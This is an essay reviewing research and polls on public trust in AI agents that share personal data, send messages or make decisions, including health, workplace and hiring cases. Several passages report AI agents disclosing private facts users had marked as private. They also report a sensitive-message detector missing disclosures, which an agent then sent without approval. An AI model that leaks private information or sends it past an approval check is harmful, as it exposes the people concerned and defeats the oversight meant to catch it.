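| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social life | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

The results for entertainment and finance fit the idea that people guard information more closely as it becomes more confidential, but the results for health don't. European and UK law treat health information as special category data, unlike bank details, yet these Americans gave blanket permission more than twice as often for health and fitness as for finance. One reason may be that many of the health tasks were fairly harmless, involving a fitness tracker, a diet planner or a hospital booking, and nobody had to decide whether to send a psychiatric record. But the tools also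 included a pregnancy app, for which participants chose "always share" 41.0% of the time.

Participants withheld some items much more often than the averages suggest. They withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, passport details 54.0% and their Social Security number 46.3%, even though tasks such as booking a flight or filing a tax return often require this information. They almost always shared the meeting details that a task needed.

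For most financial and travel data, however, people usually allowed access but wanted to be asked again. In the travel tasks, the assistant sometimes needed documents such as passport scans and visa records from the participant's online storage. In 17.8% of answers, people let it always fetch them, and in another 56.3% they let it do so once and ask again. For banking, 24.8% of answers were "always share" and 50.6% were "share this time, but ask again". In both cases the assistant got the data about three-quarters of the time, compared with 98.5% for a music app.

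Confidentiality mostly moved people from "always share," which lets the assistant decide when to release the information, to "ask again," which leaves that decision with the person. It made them want the final say more than it made them want the AI out of the task.

Participants shared data much more often when they thought the task needed it. Before giving permission, they picked out the data they believed each task required. They shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognized that it didn't, even though they had been warned. A dishonest booking tool that gave a plausible reason for asking for a passport number might therefore get it from many people who would otherwise refuse.

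People became somewhat stricter when the assistant requested more than it needed. The share of participants who never gave it blanket permission for anything was 25.6%, compared with 17.2% when it requested only what it needed. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people used forecasting models less after seeing them make mistakes.

People's general worries only partly predicted their answers. Those who had named travel as an area of concern chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% for everyone. But those who had named finance were no stricter about financial data than the rest, perhaps because nearly everyone was already careful with it.

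Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts what each person would allow, using their earlier choices and those of similar people. It matched participants' answers 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without the person's earlier choices. Using it would mean that one AI system decides what another can share. This would spare people hundreds of small questions, but about one decision in seven would be wrong, and errors would matter much more for a passport than for a playlist.

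Nobody in the study dealt with a human assistant, so it leaves open whether people refuse AI more than they would refuse a person. Someone who won't give an AI agent her child's name might not give it to a human travel agent either. The data was also hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by sharing it or to gain by withholding it.

### Messages that name somebody

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) did include a human alternative in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They asked 169 Americans about 60 situations in which somebody sends a private message. They chose situations that break ordinary privacy norms, such as telling a friend about another friend's recent trauma.

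In one situation, a friend of Emily, a woman who has survived violence from a partner, is writing to someone who knows them both. The message has nine versions, three at each of three levels of detail. The least detailed versions mention only that she is settling into a healthier routine. The next three add that she has started jogging in the mornings, joined a support meeting and had her first therapy session. The most detailed versions add where she jogs and which organisation ran the meeting. At each level, one version calls her "a friend of mine", one "our close friend" and one "Emily". "Our close friend" doesn't name her, but a mutual friend could probably work out who it is.

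The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three roles: the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. For half of the participants, the sender wrote and sent the message, while for the rest, the sender's AI assistant did so automatically. Each participant read ten of the situations and marked whether they would feel comfortable with each version.

People were less comfortable with messages that gave more detail or identified the person, but using an AI assistant did not reliably lower acceptance overall. More detail reduced comfort about as much when a person sent the message as when AI did. If confidentiality means how much a message reveals about someone's life, this experiment gives no evidence that people refuse AI more as confidentiality rises.

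Identification had a different effect. When a message was about somebody else, naming that person lowered acceptance of both kinds of sender, but more so for AI. The size of the effect has to be calculated because the statistical model uses the logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so 70% acceptance means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33.

1. The model gives the three forms of reference the values −1/√2, 0 and 1/√2. Going from "a friend of mine" to "Emily" is therefore a step of √2, or about 1.41.
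2. When people share their own information, the coefficient for the extra effect of identification under AI is −0.991. Multiplying by 1.41 gives −1.40. For information about somebody else, the coefficient is −0.542, which gives −0.77.
3. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.25 for people's own information and 0.46 for other people's.

When AI sends the message, naming the person multiplies the odds of acceptance by only a quarter or just under half of the factor that applies when a human sends it. The table shows what this would mean if 70% of people accepted the anonymous version from either sender. It uses the model's estimates for someone in the sender's role, with an average need for privacy, judging a moderately detailed message.

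| Whose information | Who sends it | Naming the person multiplies the odds by | Would accept the named version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's own | The sender | 1.19 | 73% |
| The sender's own | The sender's AI assistant | 0.29 | 41% |
| Somebody else's | The sender | 0.11 | 21% |
| Somebody else's | The sender's AI assistant | 0.05 | 11% |

Most people don't want a friend's trauma shared under her name, whoever does it, so acceptance can't fall much further when AI does it. The larger difference, 32 points, is in what people would let an assistant send about themselves.

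Privacy may not fully explain that larger difference. Some of the wording in these situations was artificial because it is hard to send an anonymous message about yourself from your own account. In one situation, the anonymous version has the sender, Jane, writing about "some Wikipedia editors" as if she weren't one of them, and the identifying version opens by announcing that Jane is speaking. People might dislike software introducing itself as them even if they have nothing to hide.

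AI did not reliably lower acceptance overall, but an overall drop is quite possible when the information is people's own. The best estimate in that case is that AI cut the odds of acceptance by about 40%, with a plausible range from a cut of about two-thirds to a tiny increase. This result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. For information about others, the estimated effect is close to zero.

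Recipients reacted unexpectedly when the message was about somebody other than the sender. They were 13 to 15 percentage points less comfortable with named versions if AI had sent them, but 14 to 16 points more comfortable with anonymous versions that gave some detail. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people feel burdened when others confide too much in them, and perhaps an anonymous account from an assistant feels less like a confidence they have to keep. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its results are better treated as ideas to test.

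The people the messages were about showed no reliable shift in either direction. This is surprising because they had the most to lose, but each group had only about 28 people, so a moderate shift could easily have gone undetected.

People also often disagreed with one another. Two participants with the same situation, role and kind of sender agreed on only 59% of the versions, compared with about 50% by chance, so an assistant that applied one rule about Emily to all its users would get it wrong for many of them. Age and general attitudes to AI didn't reliably predict who would accept what, but a strong need for privacy, measured by questionnaire, predicted more resistance to named messages. When the information was somebody else's, people whose need for privacy was well above average accepted 15.1% of named messages, and people well below average accepted 25.4%. The two groups hardly differed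 on anonymous messages.

### Why being asked less often can worry people less

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 Americans watched an agent speak for them in a simulated group chat, using their real information, and judged its messages. Before the task, each participant supplied facts that the agent would need, along with private facts that they didn't want the others in the chat to know. The chat was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a holiday discussion with two relatives, all played by language models that mostly followed a script.

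The researchers varied whether the agent could see all of a participant's information, only the part the participant hadn't marked as private, or none of it. They also varied who controlled the messages. Some participants approved or edited every message before it went out, while others could only watch as the agent sent everything itself. For the rest, the agent sent messages on its own but stopped for approval when a separate model flagged a message as containing sensitive information, which the researchers call risk-contingent autonomy.

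Participants whose AI agent could see only non-private information scored 1.39 lower on privacy concern and 1.10 higher on willingness to use the agent than participants whose agent could see everything. Both groups had the same task, so this is the clearest evidence that people become less willing to use AI when it handles confidential information. But every agent with full access also put at least one private fact into a message, so those participants' answers partly reflect having seen that happen.

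Participants whose agent asked for approval only on risky messages scored 0.79 lower on privacy concern and 0.49 higher on trust than those who approved every message. Giving this kind of agent access to private facts also raised concern less. Participants who could only watch were about as concerned as those who approved every message.

Participants worried less when the agent asked for approval selectively than when it asked every time, even though selective approval gave them less control on paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to perceived control, which was 0.48 higher with the selective agent. Approving every message is tiring, and it makes participants responsible for catching problems without helping them do so. When the agent stops only for a message that might reveal sensitive information, participants know why it stopped and have a real choice to make. Participants who could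 watch but not step in had no such choice, which may be why watching did no better than constant approval.

The warning probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers used the same detector and style of reminder in every condition. They estimate that feeling in control accounts for a 0.23 drop in concern, less than a third of the total drop. They also measured control and concern at the end, so some people may have reported feeling in control because they weren't worried.

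Some of the comfort was also misplaced. When Zhang and colleagues had people check all 2,250 messages from the study, they found that the detector had missed 61 disclosures, or about one sensitive message in six. When the detector missed a message, the agent that asked selectively sent it without anyone's approval. Participants who experienced such misses reported lower trust, so at least some of them noticed.

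Among participants whose agent had full access, 37.3% failed to recognise that it had revealed something they had marked as private, even though the chat was short and they knew it was part of a study. People ought to be at their best when checking their own secrets, and these participants did better at spotting leaks than Shaw and Nave's participants did at catching a chatbot's wrong answers. Recognition was highest with the agent that asked for approval selectively (68%), followed by the agents that always asked (62%) and never asked (58%). With about 150 people in each group, gaps of this size could be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that selective requests reassure people than that they protect them.

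### Telling a machine what you wouldn't tell a person

The danger in all three experiments is that information reaches somebody who shouldn't have it. Many chatbot users instead fear what another person will think of them.

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults, mostly young and living in the UK, who used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least weekly for emotional support. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. Seventeen said they felt safer from judgement, or from having their information passed on, with chatbots than with people. One said that a chatbot "can't form opinions about you". Another thought a chatbot was unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission".

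Six of the 24 worried about losing control of their data. One of them was April (a pseudonym), who made the remark about opinions and expected the company to use the data for advertising or in other unwelcome ways. April didn't fear the chatbot's judgement but did distrust the company behind it.

Confiding in a chatbot spared people the embarrassment of telling another person, but it could also be embarrassing to have used one. Thirteen participants described stigma or conflict over using AI for support, and one, Leigh, said it would be really embarrassing if other people saw the conversations. The participants already confided in AI every week, so their accounts can help explain why some people do this, but not how common it is.

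The effect appeared before generative AI. In a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, people felt safer disclosing private information to a virtual human, a computer character that talks with them. People also admit to more in surveys when they answer anonymously. Volpato and colleagues describe a study of people who used generative AI for help with social anxiety. Those with severe anxiety came to trust it because it seemed empathetic and didn't judge them, while those with milder anxiety held back because it was inaccurate, forgot what they had told it and misread their situation. If that is right, people with the most embarrassing things to disclose may be the most willing to tell AI.

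National surveys suggest that this group is large but still a minority. In June 2026, 35% of American chatbot users said they used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about (Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026)). Since about half of adults use chatbots, that is nearly one adult in five. More users reported using chatbots for most of the other health purposes listed, such as working out what was causing symptoms.

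For *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), Pew Research Center asked the 1,306 respondents who used chatbots for any health purpose how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Only 29% were extremely or very comfortable, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 25% were not too or not at all comfortable. Nearly all of them found the information they got from chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Asking what a rash might be reveals less than uploading a medical record, so people can find chatbots useful for awkward questions and still hold back details. The other half of the public, who don't use chatbots, didn't answer the question and would probably be less comfortable.

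An earlier survey, from late 2025, produced a lower figure for embarrassment. West Health, a group of nonprofits that works on healthcare costs, and the pollster Gallup surveyed 5,660 American adults. Among those who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days, 18% said they did so partly because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% partly because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Far more, 71%, cited speed. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) opens by claiming that most users still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations, but gives no percentage. The 18% is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because it measures why people used AI, not whom they prefer for sensitive conversations.

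The gap between 35% and 18% comes mostly from how the questions were worded. Pew asked whether people had ever done this and asked about discomfort, while West Health and Gallup asked about the past month and about being too embarrassed to talk to a person, which is harder to admit. Health Populi's *Consumers using AI for health especially motivated when people lack access* (2026) summarises research by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which a third of people who used AI for health advice said one reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. That is close to Pew's number.

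A search can be private from your doctor, family and pharmacist and still leave a record with a technology company. KFF (2026) found that 77% of Americans were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had uploaded their own test results, doctors' notes or similar records. The uploaders who were concerned seem to accept the risk in return for a quick explanation, or for not having to face somebody. Some may also misjudge the risk. Guo and colleagues cite interviews in which people who used chatbots for their mental health wrongly believed that medical confidentiality rules protected what they typed.

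The two bodies of evidence may differ because the AI has a different role in each. The studies by Wu, Guo and Zhang and their colleagues all tested AI systems that pass information on to a booking service, a friend or a group of colleagues, and people grew more cautious as the information became more confidential. People who confide in chatbots expect what they say to go no further. A chatbot that doesn't gossip or judge them is most appealing for their worst secrets, which are also the ones an AI with poor judgement could do the most harm by passing on. This is an interpretation, since no single experiment has given the same secret to AI in both roles.

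It also suggests that attitudes could change quickly. As chatbots turn into agents, the program people confide in may soon be able to send messages to others. Someone who has told a chatbot about her drinking might feel differently about that chatbot once it can write to her employer.

### Whether it changes who should decide

A person who decides on your sick leave, loan or treatment hears your confidential information and could leak it. The evidence on confiding and sharing therefore supports opposite conclusions about decisions that use such information. Few studies test these decisions directly.

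*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a Hungarian survey experiment in which 2,100 people considered hypothetical decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. Participants were randomly assigned to read about either decisions with human involvement or decisions automated by AI, not specifically generative AI. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every area except investment. Automation reduced trust less among people who had low privacy concerns, a good understanding of AI or an open personality.

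This fits the idea that worry about confidentiality is one reason people distrust AI decisions, but it doesn't prove it, because Orbán and Stefkovics varied who made the decision and not how private the information was. People who worry little about privacy may simply be more relaxed about institutions, technology or risk in general, and any of those could make them trust a machine more.

The exception for investment doesn't fit a simple link between private information and refusal. Wu's participants guarded their financial data most closely, yet in Hungary finance was the only area where people didn't trust a human more than AI. The pattern for health was the reverse. Wu's participants were willing to share health and fitness data, while Americans in the polls firmly opposed AI running their medical treatment. The studies cover different countries and tasks, and fitness data such as step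 counts differ from medical files. Even so, the information people protect doesn't seem to match the decisions they want to keep from AI. The stakes of a decision, which seemed to drive the poll answers, can be high even when the information involved isn't embarrassing.

A proper test would hold the decision fixed and vary both the information and the decider. Suppose an employee asks for three weeks of sick leave. Half of the participants read that her medical note is about a broken ankle, and half that it is about a mental breakdown. Within each half, some read that her manager decides and the others that an AI system does. The note about the breakdown should make the AI less acceptable relative to the manager if people mainly fear leaks from AI, and more acceptable if they mainly fear the manager's opinion.

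Guo and colleagues write that few studies have directly examined how delegation to AI affects people's acceptance of more detailed and identifiable disclosures. Their own study does, but it is about sending messages, and all 60 of its situations were sensitive. Zhang and colleagues also varied both the information and the degree of control, but AI wrote the messages in every group, so their study can't show how people would have felt about a human representative.

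One reason for the shortage may be the number of participants required. In the sick leave experiment, the result of interest is a difference between two differences, which takes many more people to detect than a difference of the same size between two groups. If about half of people accept each arrangement, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect would require roughly 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. A simple comparison of AI with the manager would need about 780 in total.

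On the evidence so far, people become less comfortable when AI shares information that identifies them or others, and when it can access facts they have marked as private. They often ask to approve the sharing, and they mostly refuse only for a few items, such as a passport number or a child's name. Nobody has yet shown that people also want a human to make a decision because the file behind it is more confidential. These findings are about personal information and offer little evidence about trade secrets, which some workers already paste into chatbots and which usually belong to somebody else.

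An employer or a bank could act on this evidence without waiting for a perfect study. An employee who has to report a breakdown might most want an AI system that reads her sick note, tells her manager only that the leave is approved, and asks her before sending anything else. The manager, whose opinion she fears, would not learn the diagnosis, and she would decide who else sees it. But nobody at the company would have looked at her case, which people who want to be heard would consider a loss.

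## Whether people act as they say in surveys

An employee who wants no AI near her sick note may already have asked ChatGPT about her symptoms. One American poll seems to show that combination on a national scale. In January 2026, the polling company SSRS asked 1,007 US adults about AI in healthcare. Only 42% were open to it as part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024. But 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which commissioned the poll. (A hospital has an interest in patients seeing doctors.)

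### Who made those health decisions

The hospital describes the 51% as a share of the adults surveyed. That is hard to believe, because Pew Research Center found in June that 34% of adults had ever used chatbots for any of eight health purposes, and West Health's survey from late 2025 found that one adult in four had used AI for health advice. The Ohio State poll also found that 62% used AI to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, gives the 62% as a share of AI users but, like the hospital, applies the 51% to everyone surveyed.

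The 51% most likely also covers only people who use AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, so roughly a quarter of all adults would have made such a decision. All of them could be among the 42% who were open to AI in their care. Even if the 51% did cover all adults, as few as nine adults in a hundred could have relied on AI without being open to it.

The two questions also describe different things. "AI being used as part of their care" suggests a system that a hospital chose, whereas the other question asks about a person's own health decision. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain and decides that it can wait until Monday has made an important health decision without a professional. But she made it herself, with AI advice, so her choice doesn't show that she would let AI decide. In the Ohio State poll, only 25% used AI to compare treatments or help make a treatment decision.

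Openness to AI fell while its use grew. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot in August 2024 and 51% used one in June 2026, though the wording of the question changed slightly. Ravi Tripathi, who leads health informatics at the Ohio State hospital, attributes the fall in openness to the usual hype around a new technology wearing off, and he expects a recovery within two to five years. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%, which fits his explanation, but the poll didn't ask people why they had become less open.

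People don't seem to need much trust in AI advice to act on it. Among people who had used AI for health advice in the previous 30 days, West Health found that 4% strongly trusted its accuracy and 34% distrusted it. Of these users, 14% skipped seeing a provider because of what AI told them. Most used AI alongside a doctor, though, and 84% still saw one.

Privacy worries don't reliably stop people from sharing personal data with AI either. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded medical information such as test results.

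### Letting ChatGPT play for you

Health polls depend on people remembering and admitting what they did. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recorded the choices people made with money at stake. They preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for their online experiment. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games in pairs and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's choices from human ones. The players earned about £2 each.

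- In the ultimatum game, one player has ten tokens and offers the other a share. If the other refuses, neither gets anything.
- In the trust game, one player can send two tokens, which triple on the way. The other decides how many of the six to send back.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get five tokens if they cooperate and three if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets one and the other gets eight.
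- In the stag hunt, both get eight if they cooperate and four if neither does. A lone cooperator gets one and the other gets five.
- In the coordination game, both pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one.

Each player faced every situation twice, once when ChatGPT could decide for her and once as the partner of someone for whom it could decide. In some groups, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, while in others players could choose to delegate. Some partners could respond differently to a person and to ChatGPT, and others had to make one choice without knowing which they faced.

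Players who could choose let ChatGPT make 38% of their decisions when their partner would know about it and 41% when their partner would not. They delegated least in the stag hunt (24% when the partner would know and 28% otherwise) and most when deciding whether to send tokens in the trust game (51% and 55%). Nobody checked ChatGPT's choices, so these were AI-only decisions. Fewer than one in ten Americans would accept such decisions on loans or parole, but we can learn little about parole from a game about planets played for a few pence. These players also acted roughly in line with what they said, since they rated delegation as mildly appropriate afterwards.

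The same people treated a partner worse when ChatGPT was deciding for that partner.

| What the player did | When a person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sent tokens in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned tokens in the trust game, out of six | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
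| Offered tokens in the ultimatum game, out of ten | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Players' wariness of ChatGPT was only partly justified. It returned few tokens in the trust game and rarely picked the most popular planet, but it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Anyone who refused to cooperate with it in the stag hunt therefore got five tokens instead of eight. Players couldn't learn how ChatGPT behaved, because they received no feedback between games. They rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, and they cared less about an equal split when AI made the decision, even though a real person received whatever ChatGPT won.

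The penalty disappeared when players couldn't tell who was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues combined the choices into an index that is higher when choices tend to raise the players' earnings. Players scored 0.69 when they knew a person was deciding, 0.65 when chance had given the decision to ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they didn't know. They expected other people to delegate, but when they didn't know who was deciding, they behaved as though they faced a human. In most games, the 647 judges did no better than guessing at telling ChatGPT's choices from people's when they saw only the choices. They did better once they could read the reasons, because ChatGPT's were more technical.

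People therefore had something to gain by delegating in secret, which may be why they delegated slightly more often when they could hide it. The experiment used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and a British sample of strangers who interacted only once. People who deal with the same AI repeatedly might learn to trust it, but earlier experience with ChatGPT didn't soften the reaction. Letting the other player adjust ChatGPT to her own personality by answering seven short questions, such as whether she preferred fairness or efficiency, didn't soften it either.

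### Company secrets in AI tools

In the games, players risked their own money and a stranger's, but workers who paste a customer list into a chatbot mostly risk information that belongs to their employer or its customers.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on this question, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, funded it with the University of Melbourne, whose researchers ran it independently. Among employees who use AI at work, 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool at least rarely, and 34% had done so at least sometimes. Gillespie and colleagues think the true figures may be higher, because people understate conduct that looks bad.

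Such conduct was more common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) than where they had a policy on its use (56%) or no policy at all (33%). Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that outright bans may not work. That may be right, but a ban could also produce this pattern by making careful users stop. Suppose 60 workers at a company use AI and 20 of them (33%) upload company information. If a ban makes 30 of the careful users stop, 20 of the remaining 30 (67%) are uploading, though no more information leaks than before. Some employers may also have banned generative AI because their staff were already leaking information.

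Several smaller surveys come from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Kolmogorov Law, a business-litigation firm, commissioned one in July 2026, which the Californian broadcaster KEYT reported. Okta, which sells login security, published *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). BlackFog, another security company, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and the US, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). TechIntelPro gives more detailed results from what appears to be the same survey.

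| Survey | Who paid | What workers had put into AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Company information into a public tool, 48% of AI users |
| Kolmogorov Law, 500 US workers (KEYT) | Kolmogorov Law | Any work information into a personal account, 38%; customer information, 12% |
| Okta | Okta | Confidential company documents, 29%; passwords and logins, 16% |
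| Probably BlackFog (TechIntelPro) | BlackFog | Research or data sets, 33%; employee details, 27% |

All of these sponsors benefit when employers worry about leaks, and the surveys count different things. A memo about the office party and a password are both "work information", but only the password is a serious loss. In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 23% had pasted in internal emails, memos or documents, about twice the share for customer information or contracts. Still, the figures would have to be greatly exaggerated for the practice to be rare.

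Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), from a security vendor that monitors computers, measures the data employees actually put into AI tools. Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous website, quotes its finding that 39.7% of that data was sensitive, up from 10.7% two years earlier, across seven million workers. Because this is a share of data, not of people, a few employees could account for much of the sensitive data. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), also from a security vendor, found that a small group of heavy users produces a disproportionate amount of workplace AI activity.

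Workers' behavior matches their survey answers more closely than it seems to. Gillespie and colleagues found that 53% of employees were willing to trust AI at work, either by relying on its output or by sharing information with it so that it could do tasks. That is close to the 48% who had uploaded company information. In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 64% didn't know that putting work information into a personal AI account can sometimes break the law, so many may not have seen uploading it as a serious breach.

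### Whether experience changes opinion

If using AI makes people more willing to let it decide, what they say in polls might lag behind what they do. YouGov found that frequent users are far more willing than non-users to let AI decide, and in the Melbourne study, trust in AI at work correlated with frequency of use (0.46). Both patterns could arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 40 of 100 workers trust AI and 30 of them start using it, along with 15 of the 60 who don't trust it. Then 67% of users trust AI, compared with 18% of non-users, entirely because of who chose to use it.

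Trends over time also count against the idea that use builds trust. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, AI use at work rose while average trust in AI at work fell. Trust dropped from 77% to 56% in Brazil and from 43% to 27% in Japan. Gillespie and colleagues think workers adjusted their expectations after encountering errors and made-up facts. New users may also have been more sceptical from the start.

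Random assignment removes the problem of who chooses to use AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 American workers on an online labour platform. It took place in early 2023 and ran as follows:

1. Workers answered a paid survey that included questions on using predictive algorithms instead of people for decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. They also said which of two follow-up jobs they wanted. One paid $1 and the other $3.
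2. A few days later, they learned which job they had got. Some read that an algorithm had decided and others that a named member of staff had. In reality the researchers assigned the jobs at random, and the work was identical.
3. The work was to rate eight expert comments. For some workers the comments were mostly favourable to AI, for some mostly unfavourable, and for the rest they were about fashion.
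4. Right after the work, they answered a second survey, and four to seven days later a third, which seemed to come from a different employer.

Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort. One complained that an algorithm didn't know her personally and couldn't tell how she would perform. But their views on using algorithms in public policy didn't change, whether they got the better job or the worse one. Workers who read favourable comments about AI became 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments became 8 points less likely. Even people who were sceptical at first became more favourable to AI after reading about its benefits. Views on parole and other punishments hardly changed.

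This is good evidence that being subject to one decision by an algorithmic boss doesn't make people more or less willing to have algorithms govern others. It is weaker evidence about the effect of using ChatGPT daily, because the "algorithm" made only one decision about each worker, wasn't generative AI, and wasn't something workers chose or could use for their own purposes. Someone who has relied on a chatbot every day for two years has seen much more of what it can do. Only an experiment that gave some people regular access and withheld it from others could show how much of the difference between users and non-users comes from use.

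### Why answers and conduct differ

People may object to AI making decisions about them while willingly using it to make their own. The games are the best evidence for this, because the same players delegated about four decisions in ten and then penalised partners for doing the same. In the Melbourne study, only 2% of employees thought AI alone should make managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay, and 45% chose a split of three-quarters human and one-quarter AI. Yet 66% of those who use AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. In an experiment by Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, workers responded badly to evaluation by AI. Neither performance pay nor having the AI explicitly apply human evaluators' criteria helped. Columbia University's profile of Raviv reports that Americans object more when algorithms judge individuals than when they judge groups.

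Control explains part of this difference. People can ignore a chatbot's advice about a cough, but not a decision their employer makes with software to deny them a raise. Those who use AI for themselves but reject it as a boss may want to be able to say no in both cases. This explanation fits the workers' uploads less well, because the customers whose details went into the chatbot could not refuse.

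Convenience and cost also affect what people do, and polls tend to leave them out. Telling a pollster that you want a doctor is easy, but seeing one takes money and time. Among recent users of AI for health in West Health's survey, 42% wanted help outside normal hours, 27% didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% couldn't. Among those earning under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. People who couldn't pay may sincerely prefer a doctor, so their use of AI doesn't show that they wanted it instead.

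At work, convenience mostly means speed. TechIntelPro reports that 69% of presidents and top executives thought speed outweighed privacy or security concerns, compared with 37% of administrative staff. Players in the games also saved effort by delegating, because they had to write a short justification for every decision they made themselves but not for those they gave to ChatGPT. Dvorak and colleagues acknowledge that this gave players a reason to delegate, so the 38% and 41% probably overstate how much people trusted ChatGPT's judgement. None of these studies varied how much time, money or effort the human alternative took. Researchers could do this by offering half of a group of chatbot users a free same-day appointment and counting how many still followed the chatbot's advice.

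People can also hand decisions to AI without noticing. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. Some 53% felt they had little or no say in whether AI was used, and 63% wanted more say. Telling patients about AI use was extremely or very important to 72%.

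Unnoticed delegation explains how AI can spread through hospitals and offices while most people say they don't want it to decide. In the games, players who couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was involved behaved as if it wasn't. A hospital therefore can't take a lack of complaints about its AI system as acceptance, since many patients don't know it is there. But people knowingly made the health decisions in the Ohio State poll and put company files in chatbots. Convenience and the difference between using AI and being subject to it explain these better, though the evidence doesn't show which matters more.

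## Who answers for a decision handed to AI

Many patients don't know whether their hospital uses AI, and a rejected job applicant usually knows even less. Suppose Maria applies to a furniture company for an accounts clerk job that requires five years' experience. She has six, three at each of two firms. The company screens applications with a tool it rents from a software vendor, which built it on a large AI developer's language model. The tool misses Maria's second job and marks her as underqualified. A human resources officer approves 200 rejections in 20 minutes, including Maria's, and the company notifies her by email.

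Everyone involved can blame someone else. The company bought a reputable product, the vendor told customers to check the results, and the developer supplied a general model without seeing the job advert. The officer had six seconds for each file and was using a tool that is usually right.

### What the law can hold each of them to

The employer is legally responsible for the decision. If the tool unfairly turned down women or older applicants, Maria could bring a discrimination claim, and the company could not defend itself by blaming the software. But if the tool simply misread her CV, she would probably have no claim, just as if a tired recruiter had misread it. Employers in most countries are free to reject the best candidate for a bad reason, as long as the law doesn't forbid that reason.

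The vendor has a contract with the employer and none with Maria, though courts have begun to look beyond contracts when deciding who is responsible. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Applicants might use the same reasoning against a vendor whose ratings employers follow. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections from employers that he said used its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue discrimination claims against Workday as an agent of those employers, without ruling on whether Workday had discriminated.

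The model developer has the least direct connection to Maria. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they mostly require developers to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job opportunity.

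The officer risks a reprimand at most, because outsiders can generally hold her employer to account for her mistakes. But her approval could matter a great deal to Maria, because it may take away the rights Maria would have had if no person had been involved.

### How delegating can make people less honest

Splitting a decision between several parties may also change how they behave. Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, published in Nature as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, even if it was false. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, after giving it explicit rules, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

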